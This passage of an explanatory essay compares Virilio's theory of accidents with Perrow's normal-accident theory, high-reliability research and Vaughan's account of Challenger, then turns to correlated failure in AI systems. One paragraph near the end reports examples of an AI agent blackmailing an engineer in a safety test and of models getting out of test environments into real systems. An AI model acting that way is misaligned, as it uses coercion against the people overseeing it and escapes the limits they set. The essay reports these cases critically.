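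In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, the philosopher Douglas Kellner accuses Virilio of "military-technological determinism". Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Kellner thinks Virilio learned that logic from weapons and then applied it to everything else, including home computers. As a result, Virilio missed the companies that use new machines for profit, and the people who struggle over how to use them and sometimes win. For example, the computer was at first a centralized machine for armies and large organizations, but later became a personal one. The internet let groups that the big broadcasters had shut out reach an audience.

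The history of transport is evidence against Virilio's determinism. Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976 and stopped in 2003, and no airline has flown anyone that fast since. The United States had banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and Concorde burned too much fuel for most airlines to want it. Ships have slowed down too. The fuel a ship burns per mile rises roughly with the square of its speed, so sailing 20% slower saves about 36% (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). When freight rates collapsed after 2008, container lines slowed their ships to save fuel, which they could hardly have done if speed were a force outside their control.

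Virilio could answer that signals are different, because a shipping line that slows down loses some customers, while a trader who arrives second gets nothing. Trading firms choose to speed up, but none can safely slow down unless the others do. His military model describes this well, since an army also needs only to be faster than its opponent. But even here, the rules of the market create the pressure to be fast. Budish and his colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, perhaps ten times a second. Arriving a millisecond before a rival would then seldom be worth much, so firms would have little reason to pay for the extra speed.

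Kellner also complains that Virilio left out the benefits of technology. Virilio told Armitage that he had nothing against the internet, only against the propaganda for it. He saw himself as an art critic of technology, in a field where "Yes and Amen" was the only opinion allowed. Kellner accepts that the promoters needed an opponent. But a critic who leaves it to advertisers to describe the benefits hasn't weighed them against the harms, so he can't say whether the technology was worth having.

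Kellner erred in the other direction. Writing in the late 1990s, he saw a softer, less destructive and more ecological "Microsoft capitalism" replacing the military kind, though he added that it was too early to judge. But by 2024 the world's data centers were using more electricity than the United Kingdom.

### The world as a single whole

In *Virilio and Total Thought*, Sean Cubitt rejects Kellner's label and calls Virilio an "epistemological determinist", someone who thinks a way of knowing drives events more than machines do. In his late books Virilio attacked "logicism", the habit of turning everything, including human behavior, into numbers that a computer can model. Software can predict a war or a climate disaster this way, but it presents the disaster as a scenario to manage and leaves no time to decide to avoid it. Cubitt says Virilio saw this kind of knowledge as the source of power,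 while others would see it as only a symptom. Cubitt's label fits the late books better than Kellner's, but it leaves the question about money open because models have owners too. For example, an insurer can use a flood map to set a tenant's premium, which the tenant can't do even with the same map.

Cubitt is more interested in how Virilio came to treat separate accidents as parts of one catastrophe. Treating them together is useful because specialists who each study one system can miss how the systems affect each other. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, emergency blackouts cut power to some natural gas facilities, which then could not supply gas-fired power stations. Anyone who had checked the two industries separately would have thought Texas was better prepared than it was.

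The disadvantage is that people who speak for the whole world usually speak from one part of it. Cubitt recalls that feminist and postcolonial writers found exclusions of race, class and sex beneath the Enlightenment's claims to be universal, and he calls Virilio "a prophet for the wealthy world". The CrowdStrike failure supports Cubitt's point, since it barely affected China, where few companies had bought the software. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 2.2 billion people were not online in 2025.

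Cubitt also objects that Virilio made the media seem all-powerful, when errors, glitches and uncooperative audiences keep disrupting them. That is an odd omission for a theorist of accidents. Even so, Cubitt still wants to think about the planet as a whole. He points out that Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, also rejected global solutions, in order to resist limits on clearing land by fire.

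The scale of Virilio's theory makes it hard to use in research. An investigator who believes that speed causes accidents still doesn't know which records to ask for. A sociologist of accidents would start with the organizations involved and ask who knew about the flaw, who had the authority to stop work and who saved money by leaving things alone. For September 11, which Virilio called an accident, the sociologist would look at airport security and at the intelligence agencies that failed to share what they knew. The sociologist would also keep investigating after the public had lost interest. When a blackout turns out not to be sabotage, people are relieved that it was only an accident, although the weak system that failed is still in use.

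### The borrowed physics

In *Fashionable Nonsense* (1998), the physicists Sokal and Bricmont attacked French writers who misuse science and devoted a chapter to Virilio. They sympathized with many of his political views but thought his physics did nothing to support those views. Virilio wrote that acceleration and deceleration are what physicists call positive and negative velocity, but acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes. He called mass multiplied by velocity the "logistic equation", but that product is momentum. The logistic equation describes, among other things, how a population grows until it reaches a limit. He also wrote that electrons move at the speed of light, which is impossible under relativity because they have mass.

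His most ambitious borrowing was the interval, which in relativity combines the distance between two events with the time between them. Its square is the square of the distance minus the square of how far light travels in that time. Suppose one trade happens in Chicago and another in New York, about 1,150 kilometers away. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so it takes about 3.8 milliseconds to get there.

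| Time between the trades | Calculation, in square kilometers | Kind of interval | Could the first trade affect the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1,150² − 300² = +1,232,500 | space-like | no |
| about 3.8 milliseconds | 1,150² − 1,150² = 0 | light-like | only by a signal at the speed of light |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,150² − 3,000² = −7,677,500 | time-like | yes |

In *Open Sky*, Virilio claimed that the light-like interval had emerged only recently and had transformed humanity's relationship with its surroundings. But starlight crossed such intervals long before the telephone existed. As Sokal and Bricmont say, he made a banal observation about telecommunications sound profound.

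Virilio's best answer is his remark to Armitage that he meant relativity as people live it. He said they interpret it through their phone calls and schedules, as a musician interprets a score. This defends his use of relativity as a metaphor, but it doesn't excuse the passages in which he quotes a physics textbook and names equations, because he presents those as physics.

In his 2000 essay, Armitage defends Virilio differently, by reading his work as an ethical and emotional response to technology. He doubts there is much to gain from trying to establish whether it is true. But in the same essay he praises Virilio for having forecast cultural developments almost without exception, and judging a forecast requires asking whether it came true.

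Virilio's claims about accidents don't depend on his physics. His point that inventing the ship also invented the shipwreck doesn't rely on relativity, and a failure can become worldwide just by spreading faster than people can respond. Without the physics, though, he can't argue that the world had recently reached an absolute limit, the speed of light, and therefore faced a new kind of accident. Traders' signals already travelled at close to that speed in 2005, yet by 2011 the opportunities traders were chasing lasted only one-fourteenth as long.

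### Who chooses the speed, and who pays?

CrowdStrike's customers wanted protection from new attacks as quickly as possible, and the company sold it to them. The insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated that the faulty file cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10% to 20%. Delta put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers answered that the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions, or at most 2% of Delta's figure. Delta sued, and in 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case go ahead, but stranded passengers and hospital patients had no contract with CrowdStrike.

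A limit on liability can affect how fast a company releases its software. Suppose staged releases would cost a company $1 million a year and prevent a failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $5 billion of damage. They would save society an average of $50 million a year. But if the company had to pay for only $60 million of the damage, they would save it an average of just $600,000 a year, so it would make more money by releasing to every customer at once. Fear of losing customers gives a company another reason to stage releases, but CrowdStrike adopted them only after its own failure.

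In the Flash Crash, many of the losers were ordinary investors who had left stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a set level. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that more than $2 billion of these orders were triggered in the half hour around the crash. She calculated that if they sold at an average of 10% below the day's closing price, those investors lost over $200 million. The exchanges canceled only the most extreme trades, so somebody who had sold at half price got nothing back. On ordinary days, the same investors had benefited from automated trading because it made buying and selling cheaper. Speed explains how the crash reached them so quickly, but not why they bore the loss, which depended on the rules for canceling trades.

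### How to tell the two explanations apart

The best evidence for speed comes from the Flash Crash. According to the joint CFTC and SEC report, the same mutual fund company had made an equally large sale within the previous year. That time it used human traders and several programs, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On May 6 the new program sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes, about 15 times as fast, and the market crashed. This is only one pair of sales, though, and they differed in more than speed. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt on May 6, and unlike the earlier methods, the new program didn't take price into account.

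The best evidence for the role of incentives comes from the 2008 financial crisis, which Virilio considered the perfect integral accident. American lenders could resell a mortgage more easily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. In 2010 the economist Benjamin Keys and three colleagues reported that loans just above 620 defaulted 10% to 25% more often than loans just below it, though the borrowers had slightly better scores. Lenders had apparently checked borrowers less carefully when someone else would bear the loss. Both groups passed through the same financial system at the same speed. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman later argued that lenders changed their checks at 620 for other reasons, so this evidence is disputed too.

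Who owns a system may matter less to its safety than the rules it runs under. Britain privatized its railways in the 1990s without making the trains much faster or slower. The transport researcher Andrew Evans found that train accidents kept falling afterward and were fewer than expected from the earlier trend. Rules and resources seem to matter a lot in aviation. Barnett and Reig Torra found that from 2018 to 2022 a passenger was more than 30 times as likely to die on a flight in the countries with the worst records as in the safest ones. Jets fly at about the same speed everywhere, so speed can't explain the gap, though aircraft age, airports and weather also differ.

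To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change one thing at a time. The American exchange IEX sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. If exchanges with such a delay had fewer sudden collapses than others with similar owners and rules, that would be evidence that speed is the cause. But the delay is far too short for a person to react, so this comparison would test only whether the race between machines is dangerous. Staged software releases, which last minutes or hours, would test whether people need time to respond.

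Comparing two groups of software companies would be more revealing. Regulators would require one group to release its updates in stages, with no change in liability. The other group could release updates as fast as it liked but would have to pay for all the damage it caused. If worldwide failures became rarer in the first group, speed was causing harm whatever the companies' motives. If they became rarer in the second group because those companies tested more carefully and released just as quickly, the incentives were the cause. If the second group had fewer failures because it chose to slow down, speed would still have caused the accidents, but the companies would have been releasing updates that fast for financial reasons.

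## How does normal-accident theory differ from Virilio's?

Charles Perrow (1925–2019), an American sociologist, thought that some accidents come from the way a system's parts fit together, whatever its owners want. He had spent years explaining organizations by who held power in them. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalls that someone asked him in 1979 for a paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and he decided that something other than power was involved. His book *Normal Accidents* came out in 1984, a year after *Pure War*. Like Virilio, he held that some technologies bring disasters that no amount of care will prevent, but he also tried to work out which ones.

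### Complexity and coupling

Perrow starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. The design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment can all fail, as his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains. Usually a backup or an alarm handles the problem. Occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and the safeguards don't help because they weren't designed for that combination.

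This is most likely in a system with high interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways operators didn't plan and can't see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can appear somewhere that seems unrelated to its cause. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A line of 100 parts, each affecting only the next, has 99 connections to check. If any part can affect any other, there are 4,950 pairs and almost four million groups of four. Most of these combinations are harmless, but there are too many to test.

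Whether the trouble spreads depends on how tightly coupled the system is, meaning how little slack it has. In a tightly coupled system, the process can't wait, the steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to do the job, and the only spare supplies and staff are those the designers provided. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher is ill, someone else can take the class or the students can have it next week. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so if it cracks, engineers may be unable to stop the water, but they understand what is happening.

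Perrow put many kinds of organization on a chart with these two dimensions. Some of his examples are:

| | Simple ("linear") interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | dams, power grids, railways | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons |
| Loose coupling | assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | universities, research firms, mining |

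Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to what Perrow called normal accidents, or system accidents. "Normal" refers to the accident's origin, not its frequency. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), written for a university course, quotes Perrow's explanation: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Car crashes happen every day, but few are normal accidents, because it is usually obvious what went wrong. Perrow called these far more common accidents component failure accidents and thought people could prevent them. He argued that they often don't because production pressure overrides safety, investigators blame the operator, and the public bears much of the cost.

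### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat away from the core under high pressure. It passed the heat to a secondary loop, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. Perrow counted four failures on March 28, 1979, and according to Piccard all of them took place within the first 13 seconds:

1. At about 4 a.m. the main pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because a small leak of water had caused a false signal. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor did.
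2. Backup pumps started but could not deliver any water, because maintenance workers had left two valves closed. A repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. Operators found the closed valves eight minutes later.
3. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pressure rose in the primary loop. A relief valve opened to let some out. It should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open.
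4. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

Cooling water was now escaping, and the operators didn't know. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the primary loop, which normally showed that the core was covered. But the open valve was on top of that tank, so water rose in the tank even as the core was losing it. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains. Later they switched off the main cooling pumps, which had begun to shake.

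More than two hours passed before someone who had just come on shift realized what was wrong, and a worker closed another valve to stop the leak. About half the core had melted, and the reactor never ran again. The building around the reactor held, and the two million people in the area received an average dose of about one millirem, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The NRC found no detectable effects on anyone's health.

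Perrow argued that the operators could easily have handled any one of these four failures. Three had happened before. Together, the four produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by doing what their training required.

A normal accident need not become a catastrophe. In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Perrow reports that the US government later counted 17 releases in the country over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind and a crowd nearby with no warning. Virilio said less about accidents that stop short of catastrophe, and nearly all his examples are disasters.

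### Safety devices that make things worse

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* argues that added precautions can create new kinds of accident because they make a system more complex. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was a safety measure that engineers had installed after an earlier problem with the relief valve. At Chernobyl, operators were testing a safety system when the reactor exploded.

Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. Suppose also that each backup stops nine out of ten such faults but has a 0.05% chance a year of starting an accident of its own.

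| Backups | Fault gets past every backup | A backup starts an accident | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.15% | about 0.15% |

The first backup makes the plant almost seven times safer, but the third makes it more dangerous than it was with two. By Perrow's argument, engineers can still use backups, but they have to count the harm a safety device can do, as they would with any other part. The Amazon outage of October 2025 began with a backup arrangement of this kind, when one copy of a program deleted the list that another had just installed.

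People can also undermine a backup. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that guards may shirk if each assumes another is watching, and that managers may take bigger risks because they feel protected. His third concern was that the extra units may share a flaw. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

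### Who should be in charge?

Perrow thought that organizations running complex, tightly coupled systems need to be both decentralized and centralized, and he doubted that they could be both at once. When failures interact in strange ways, the people closest to them are most likely to understand them, so those people need the freedom to act on their own judgment. But in a tightly coupled system, whatever one person does immediately affects everyone else, and only the people at the top can see the whole system, so they need to set procedures in advance and insist that everyone follow them.

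At Three Mile Island, operators uncovered the core by following a rule against filling the tank, which was sensible in the situations it was written for. But a plant where operators ignore the rules whenever they think they know better would hardly be safer. Piccard concludes that all nuclear plants will be "badly run" in one way or the other.

Since better management could not solve this, Perrow proposed judging each technology by how much harm it could do and how much the alternatives would cost. Piccard's review gives his three verdicts:

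- **Abandon** nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which could cause a catastrophe and which he thought people could replace cheaply.
- **Restrict** some marine transport and DNA research, which are risky but harder to do without.
- **Tolerate and improve** chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road travel.

Perrow's verdict on nuclear power is his weakest. It depends on what would replace the reactors, and he left out the pollution from coal and oil because it doesn't come from accidents. His verdict on nuclear weapons is easier to defend because the worst outcome is so much larger, although governments that rely on deterrence would dispute that cheap alternatives exist.

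In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow worried less about complexity and more about size. According to American Scientist's review, he blamed modern vulnerability on concentrations of energy (including explosive and toxic substances), people, and economic and political power. One of his examples was a 90-ton tank car of chlorine gas, which could endanger up to seven million people if a tornado or a terrorist broke it open near a city. He proposed to "shrink the targets". Smaller containers might leak more often, since there would be more of them, but a fire department could handle each leak.

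He also wanted organizations to be smaller. In *Getting to Catastrophe* he contrasts the huge textile mills of nineteenth-century New England, which owned whole towns, with the many small firms around Philadelphia. When one Philadelphia firm lacked orders, its workers moved to another nearby. A modular system limits the damage from a failure in the same way, because the other modules can keep working.

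### Organizations that rarely fail

In 1984, the year Perrow's book appeared, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started looking for organizations that did dangerous work but had few accidents. They were Todd La Porte, a political scientist, Karlene Roberts, a psychologist, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, later joined them. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and their work became known as high-reliability theory.

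*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that serious mistakes were very rare on aircraft carriers, even though jets take off and land on a short, moving, oily deck, among bombs and running engines. The crew's average age is barely above 20, and nearly the whole crew changes every 40 months. In April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* reached its 250,000th landing using arresting cables, which catch each plane as it touches down. Sailors had set the four cable engines for the plane's weight each time, about a million settings in all, and the records showed no mistake that had cost an aircraft. Experienced sailors thought that six or seven serious errors of this kind had happened in the entire fleet in 20 years.

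Rochlin and colleagues gave several reasons. As many as a dozen people might listen in while the crew set the engines, and any of them could notice a wrong number. Officers knew one another's jobs well enough to take over. Training never stopped, so high turnover kept people alert and brought in ideas from other ships. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by just two weeks to save money, the risks visibly increased.

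The carriers also provided a possible answer to Perrow's dilemma. Their formal hierarchy was steep, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck had a duty to stop everything if they saw a danger. Nobody punished them if they turned out to be wrong. Weick argued that a strong shared culture makes this possible, because people who have learned the same priorities can decide separately and still act together.

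La Porte and Paula Consolini saw something similar in air traffic control. Supervisors oversaw the controllers when traffic was light, but as it became heavy, rank mattered less and colleagues gathered behind the busiest controllers to watch for trouble.

Neither case clearly refutes Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep planes about five miles apart, and Perrow said that separation rules had made the system more loosely coupled. The carrier researchers thought flight operations were tightly coupled, but a sailor can stop them for a few minutes while planes overhead circle for as long as their fuel lasts. Nobody at Three Mile Island could stop the core from producing heat. Air traffic control and the carriers may have been reliable partly because their work allowed a pause.

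The Berkeley researchers also chose organizations that were already doing well, so they could not tell whether failing organizations had the same habits. In her retrospective chapter in *Organizing for Reliability*, Roberts acknowledges that the units studied weren't necessarily representative of the larger organizations around them. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a 2024 study of air traffic control, reports a gap between the theory and practice.

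Still, carriers did get much safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy had fewer and better planes by then, and the angled flight deck had made landing less dangerous, so organization can't explain the whole decline. But a technology that would look hopeless on Perrow's chart had a lot of room for improvement.

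### Nuclear near misses

Sagan gave the two theories a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal. The case should have favored high-reliability theory, because the arsenal was well funded and strictly disciplined, and the people running it had strong reasons to avoid mistakes. If the theory didn't work there, it would be hard to trust elsewhere.

*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces Sagan's comparison of high-reliability theory with Perrow's normal-accident theory. High-reliability theorists expect organizations to put safety first, benefit from backups and learn from errors. Perrow's followers expect safety to compete with other goals, backups to add confusion, and people to hide or misreport what went wrong.

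Sagan found many incidents that fit the pessimistic column. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Linked alarms rang at other bases, but faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin triggered the wrong one, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway believing war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving out and flashing his headlights. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) discusses another incident from Sagan's book. That same week, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California went ahead with a scheduled test of an Atlas missile, although other missiles at the base now carried warheads. Apparently nobody had asked how the Soviet Union would interpret the launch.

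The case that best fits Perrow's theory involves a precaution. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the station. If it had hit the station, or if a bomb had exploded, commanders might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, which was what they expected to see in a Soviet attack.

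Optimists can reply that no bomb went off, no war started, and the officer in the car did what a sailor on a carrier deck would do. Sagan thought this reply gave the organization credit for luck, and he found that the organization often failed to learn from such incidents. Borrie reports that Sagan concluded that people who expect nuclear weapons to be managed safely forever should have to prove it.

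A rough calculation supports him. Borrie also reproduces a Chatham House think tank list of 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when several countries came close to using nuclear weapons. If each had a 2% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through all 13 was 77% (0.98 to the 13th power). If each had a 10% chance, it was still 25%. The absence of nuclear use on these occasions is therefore compatible with an unacceptably high risk.

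### Which accidents are normal?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has been Perrow's most persistent critic. His *The limits of normal accident theory* argues that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its terms badly and is wrong in some important respects. Fifteen years later, his *Issues in safety science* again named it among the field's widely cited but problematic theories.

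The complaint about definitions is easy to confirm. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow calls mining a linear system in the text but puts it on the complex side of his chart. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that Bhopal and Chernobyl met his criteria, but Perrow said neither was a system accident, because both resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. He also changed his emphasis on the Fukushima accident of March 2011. That November, Perrow (2011) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that normal accidents would produce disasters like Fukushima. A year later, after the plant's owner admitted it had ignored warnings, he said Fukushima was not a normal accident.

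By then Perrow was defining a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. Three Mile Island doesn't fit that definition, since Perrow himself wrote that the company hadn't seemed to try very hard. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Ohio's Davis-Besse reactor, which had the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, and an inspector raised concerns without result, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS (2019). Hopkins argued in 2001 that ordinary management failures were enough to explain Three Mile Island, which would mean that Perrow's model case isn't an example of his theory.

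Perrow's concepts may still be measurable. He cites work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who found ways to rate complexity and coupling at petrochemical plants, and says that their results support him. This is the right kind of study, provided the raters don't know which plants have had accidents. The MIT systems-safety paper *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls Perrow "unnecessarily pessimistic" because designers can reduce complexity once they know it is dangerous. Perrow agreed that they sometimes do, citing the jet engine, which is simpler than the piston engine it replaced.

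The sociologist John Downer found a different reason to think that some accidents are unavoidable. In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its roof tore off. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. The failure was simple, involving metal, glue and rivets. Boeing had tested the fuselage and designed it so that a crack would open only a small flap and let the air out safely. But this plane had made almost 90,000 short flights in salty air. The glue had failed at the joints, and many tiny cracks had joined up.

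Downer argues that a test is never quite the same as real use. Engineers have to decide which differences matter, and a reasonable decision can turn out to be wrong. More tests would help but would depend on more such decisions. When an accident comes from a mistaken belief that people had good reason to hold, he calls it an epistemic accident. Such accidents can happen to simple objects, so Downer extends inevitability further than Perrow did. They also better support Virilio's idea that accidents reveal something, because engineers can learn from the failure of one old 737's roof how others will fail. Engineers learn less from a unique combination of failures like the one at Three Mile Island.

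Still, an accident that seems unforeseeable often could have been foreseen. Federal investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance program for failing to detect the damage, and a passenger said afterward that she had noticed a crack while boarding.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Virilio wrote his museum essay soon afterward and treated the disaster as characteristic of its technology. Perrow considered it an avoidable mistake. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for nearly a decade and reached a different conclusion from either of them.

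Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) starts years before the launch. The O-rings in the shuttle's booster joints were supposed to keep hot gas out completely. In 1981 engineers found that gas had damaged one. They studied the damage and concluded that the safety margin was sufficient, and the shuttle flew again. When they found more damage, they treated it as something they already understood and allowed a little more. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to a departure from the standard until it becomes the new standard. At each step the engineers followed the rules and wrote down their reasons.

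The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because near-freezing weather was expected. NASA managers questioned their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which included one in warm weather, so the effect of temperature looked unclear. The presidential commission later included the flights without ring damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would be among the seven with damaged rings was 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300.

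NASA's managers had also grown used to success. Piccard repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at around 1 in 100. In 2003 NASA lost Columbia after insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. This is strong evidence for Vaughan, because the same pattern recurred at NASA with a different part.

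Vaughan's explanation doesn't depend on complexity, and speed plays a smaller role in it than in Virilio's. The final decision to launch was rushed, but the slide toward it took five years. Perrow objected that she put too much weight on culture when managers had simply used their power to overrule engineers. Both accounts fit the night before the launch, but Vaughan's better explains why the engineers themselves had approved the earlier flights.

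### Perrow and Virilio compared

| | Perrow | Virilio |
|---|---|---|
| What is inevitable? | occasional system accidents, most of them not catastrophes | a new kind of accident with each invention, and in time a worldwide one |
| For which technologies? | those that are both complex and tightly coupled | all of them |
| By what mechanism? | small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw, and there is no slack to stop them | the accident comes with the invention, and instant communication makes it global |
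| What does speed do? | it is one part of tight coupling, and matters when people can't keep up | it is the main cause of worldwide accidents |
| What is the evidence? | accident reports, compared across industries | history, news stories, analogies and his own experience |
| What is the remedy? | abandon, restrict or redesign some systems, and break up large concentrations | study accidents and put them on display before they happen |

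The biggest difference is that Perrow exempts simple or loosely coupled systems from his theory, while Virilio exempts no technology. Virilio could have said of the 1975 Banqiao dam collapse that the flood was invented with the dam. For Perrow, a dam failure is a component failure that better design or inspection could prevent, though he never claimed that dams are safe. With enough dams and enough years, some preventable failure is almost certain to happen, as the earlier arithmetic about flights shows. The exemption still matters when deciding how to spend a limited safety budget. Spending on dam inspections should keep reducing accidents, but at a nuclear plant, if Perrow is right, more care of the same kind eventually stops helping and only a different design will.

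They also disagreed about the world as a whole. Perrow had taken the year 2000 problem seriously, and when the date passed quietly he gave repairs some of the credit. But the failures that did occur stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought. He now saw his theory as applying to single systems, such as a plant or an airplane. Between systems, people often find other ways to get things done. Virilio went on predicting the integral accident, and in 2008 he called the financial crisis a perfect example of one. Perrow thought that complexity and coupling had made the crisis worse, but that bankers had ignored years of warnings because they were making too much money.

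Perrow and Virilio would each miss something in the more recent failures. The Flash Crash fits Perrow's theory well, since the selling program and the high-frequency traders' computers all worked as designed and the trouble came from the combination. CrowdStrike's faulty file was a component failure that became worldwide because so many organizations had the same supplier, which a chart that rates one system at a time would not show. Perrow's later work on concentration would help more there, as would Virilio's insistence on looking at the whole network.

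Perrow's theory is easier to refute than Virilio's, at least in part. Researchers could rate a few hundred plants for complexity and coupling without looking at their safety records, and then count the serious accidents at plants that took similar care. If the complex, tightly coupled plants did no worse, Perrow would be wrong. His claim that an accident must happen eventually is harder to refute because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, no record without a normal accident rules out a future one. But a long record without one does limit how likely an accident can be. If the true rate were one accident per 1,000 years of operation, the chance of 3,000 such years without any would be only about 5%.

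Perrow made at least one testable forecast, and it was wrong. In *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month, but in 2024, with far more people flying, there were only seven fatal accidents. It is hard to imagine a similar test for Virilio, since his integral accident has no date and anyone can name a way for any object to fail.

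## Do AI systems fail together, and too fast to stop?

Perrow's chart treats each system separately, but thousands of organizations now rent the same few AI models. If a popular model has a flaw, a bank, a hospital and a school can make the same mistake on the same day without any contact with one another. Some writers think Virilio predicted this.

### Virilio and the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Yuk Hui builds on Virilio with two kinds of chance from Aristotle's *Physics*. *Tuché*, or luck, happens to people acting on purpose, as when a man goes to the market and runs into someone who owes him money. *Automaton* covers chance in general, including when a stool falls and happens to land on its feet. Hui argues that people have kept building their reasoning into machines to protect themselves from luck, and that automation is now producing a new kind of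 luck.

Hui also goes beyond Virilio by describing a "second nature", in which technology and the natural world have grown into a single structure. His example is Fukushima, where an earthquake led to a nuclear accident. He distinguishes this from the older philosophical idea that the laws of nature might have been different. The distinction is useful because people built the second nature and could have built it differently.

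Hui's evidence from computing is thinner. He cites the Flash Crash, and his talk *On Algorithmic Catastrophe* calls such crashes the most obvious case. He also cites the rule at Amazon's cloud business that "everything fails", but Amazon's engineers use that rule to plan for failure by keeping spare copies. Automated systems can surprise the people who build them, but a few examples can't show whether the surprises are becoming more frequent or more harmful. Hui's most useful source is Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener warned in 1960 that people might understand everything a machine does and still lose control of it, because they understand it more slowly than it acts.

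Shahnaz Bashir (2026), who studies AI-generated media, applies Virilio's ideas to AI more directly in an essay in Fortune. Bashir thinks Virilio's writing on accidents, speed and worldwide failure explains the present better than anything written since. Bashir's examples include an AI agent that blackmailed an engineer in a safety test at the company Anthropic, criminals who used agents for extortion, and models that got out of test environments and into real organizations' systems.

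These examples support the claim about new accidents better than the claim about worldwide failure. The blackmailed engineer was fictional, the criminals meant to do harm, and none of the events happened everywhere at once. Showing that AI makes an integral accident more likely would require evidence that many systems share the same weaknesses and act too fast for anyone to step in.

### When everyone hires with the same algorithm

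Farmers who all plant the same crop can lose it to a single disease. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, carries a similar risk. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even if the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same list of applicants. One applicant is a star and the rest are ordinary. Each firm's own recruiters rank the star first 60% of the time and last the other 40%. A software company sells an algorithm that ranks her first 80% of the time and last the other 20%. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

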